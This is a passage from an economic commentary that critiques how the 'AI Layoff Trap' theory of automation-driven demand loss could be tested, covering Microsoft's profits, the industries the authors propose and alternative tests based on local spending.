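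Profits at the largest technology companies do not fit the paper's proposed sign. In October 2026 Microsoft reported a quarterly profit of $36.6 billion while offering voluntary exits to 60,000 employees, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The newspaper linked the offer to the company's shift towards AI services. Some of those employees may stay, and Microsoft may have made the offer more to free up money for AI than to have AI do their work.

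Microsoft is a poor test of the theory. It is one of the dominant companies that Falk and Tsoukalas set aside, and it sells AI to other businesses, so it receives part of what they stop paying in wages. Its profits could rise even while the trap was hurting its customers. The relevant profits are those of restaurants, shops, phone companies and other businesses that sell to ordinary households and have many competitors. Even if those profits fell, automation might not be the cause.

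### The industries the authors suggest studying

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effect first in customer support, software services and back-office finance. In customer support, they say, thousands of firms are replacing staff with AI agents at the same time. Their example is the business software company Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 support workers. In software services, a researcher could compare the number of employees with the amount of work they produce. The investment bank Goldman Sachs and the Indian outsourcing firm Infosys have deployed Devin, a coding agent sold by the company Cognition. According to the paper, Devin lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. In back-office finance, banks already have to report a great deal to regulators.

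These industries are sensible places to measure how quickly companies automate, but much less suitable for finding lost sales, because the people laid off are hardly ever the industry's customers. Call-centre workers don't buy call-centre services, and programmers at outsourcing companies don't hire outsourced programmers. The spending share in these two industries is close to zero, so the demand loss per task and the predicted wedge are too. Banks do serve households, but if banks together received 3% of workers' income, the wedge would be only about two percentage points.

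Profits in these industries might fall for simpler reasons. If one engineer can do the work of five, clients of an outsourcing company will ask for a lower price or do the work themselves. The company would then lay people off and earn less, which is the sign that *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes, even though no household had cut its spending. A test in software services could therefore appear to confirm the theory when the real cause was cheaper software development.

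A more convincing test would measure sales at the businesses where laid-off workers used to spend their money. Suppose two similar towns differ mainly in how many people work in customer support, and employers in one replace most of those workers with AI. If the theory is right about demand, restaurants and shops in that town, including those that do not use AI, should lose sales compared with those in the other. Researchers could measure this with card payments, and use tax or payroll records to see how much income the former support workers had recovered after one, two and five years.

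That would test whether layoffs take sales from other firms, but not whether competition makes firms automate more, which is the part of the theory specific to Falk and Tsoukalas. To test that, a researcher would need to compare employers that receive very different shares of local spending. The best test cases may be towns where one company employs many residents and sells them much of what they buy. The model predicts that such a company will automate less than a similar employer whose customers live elsewhere. Such towns are rare today, so the central claim may remain hard to test even if AI begins to displace workers on a large scale.
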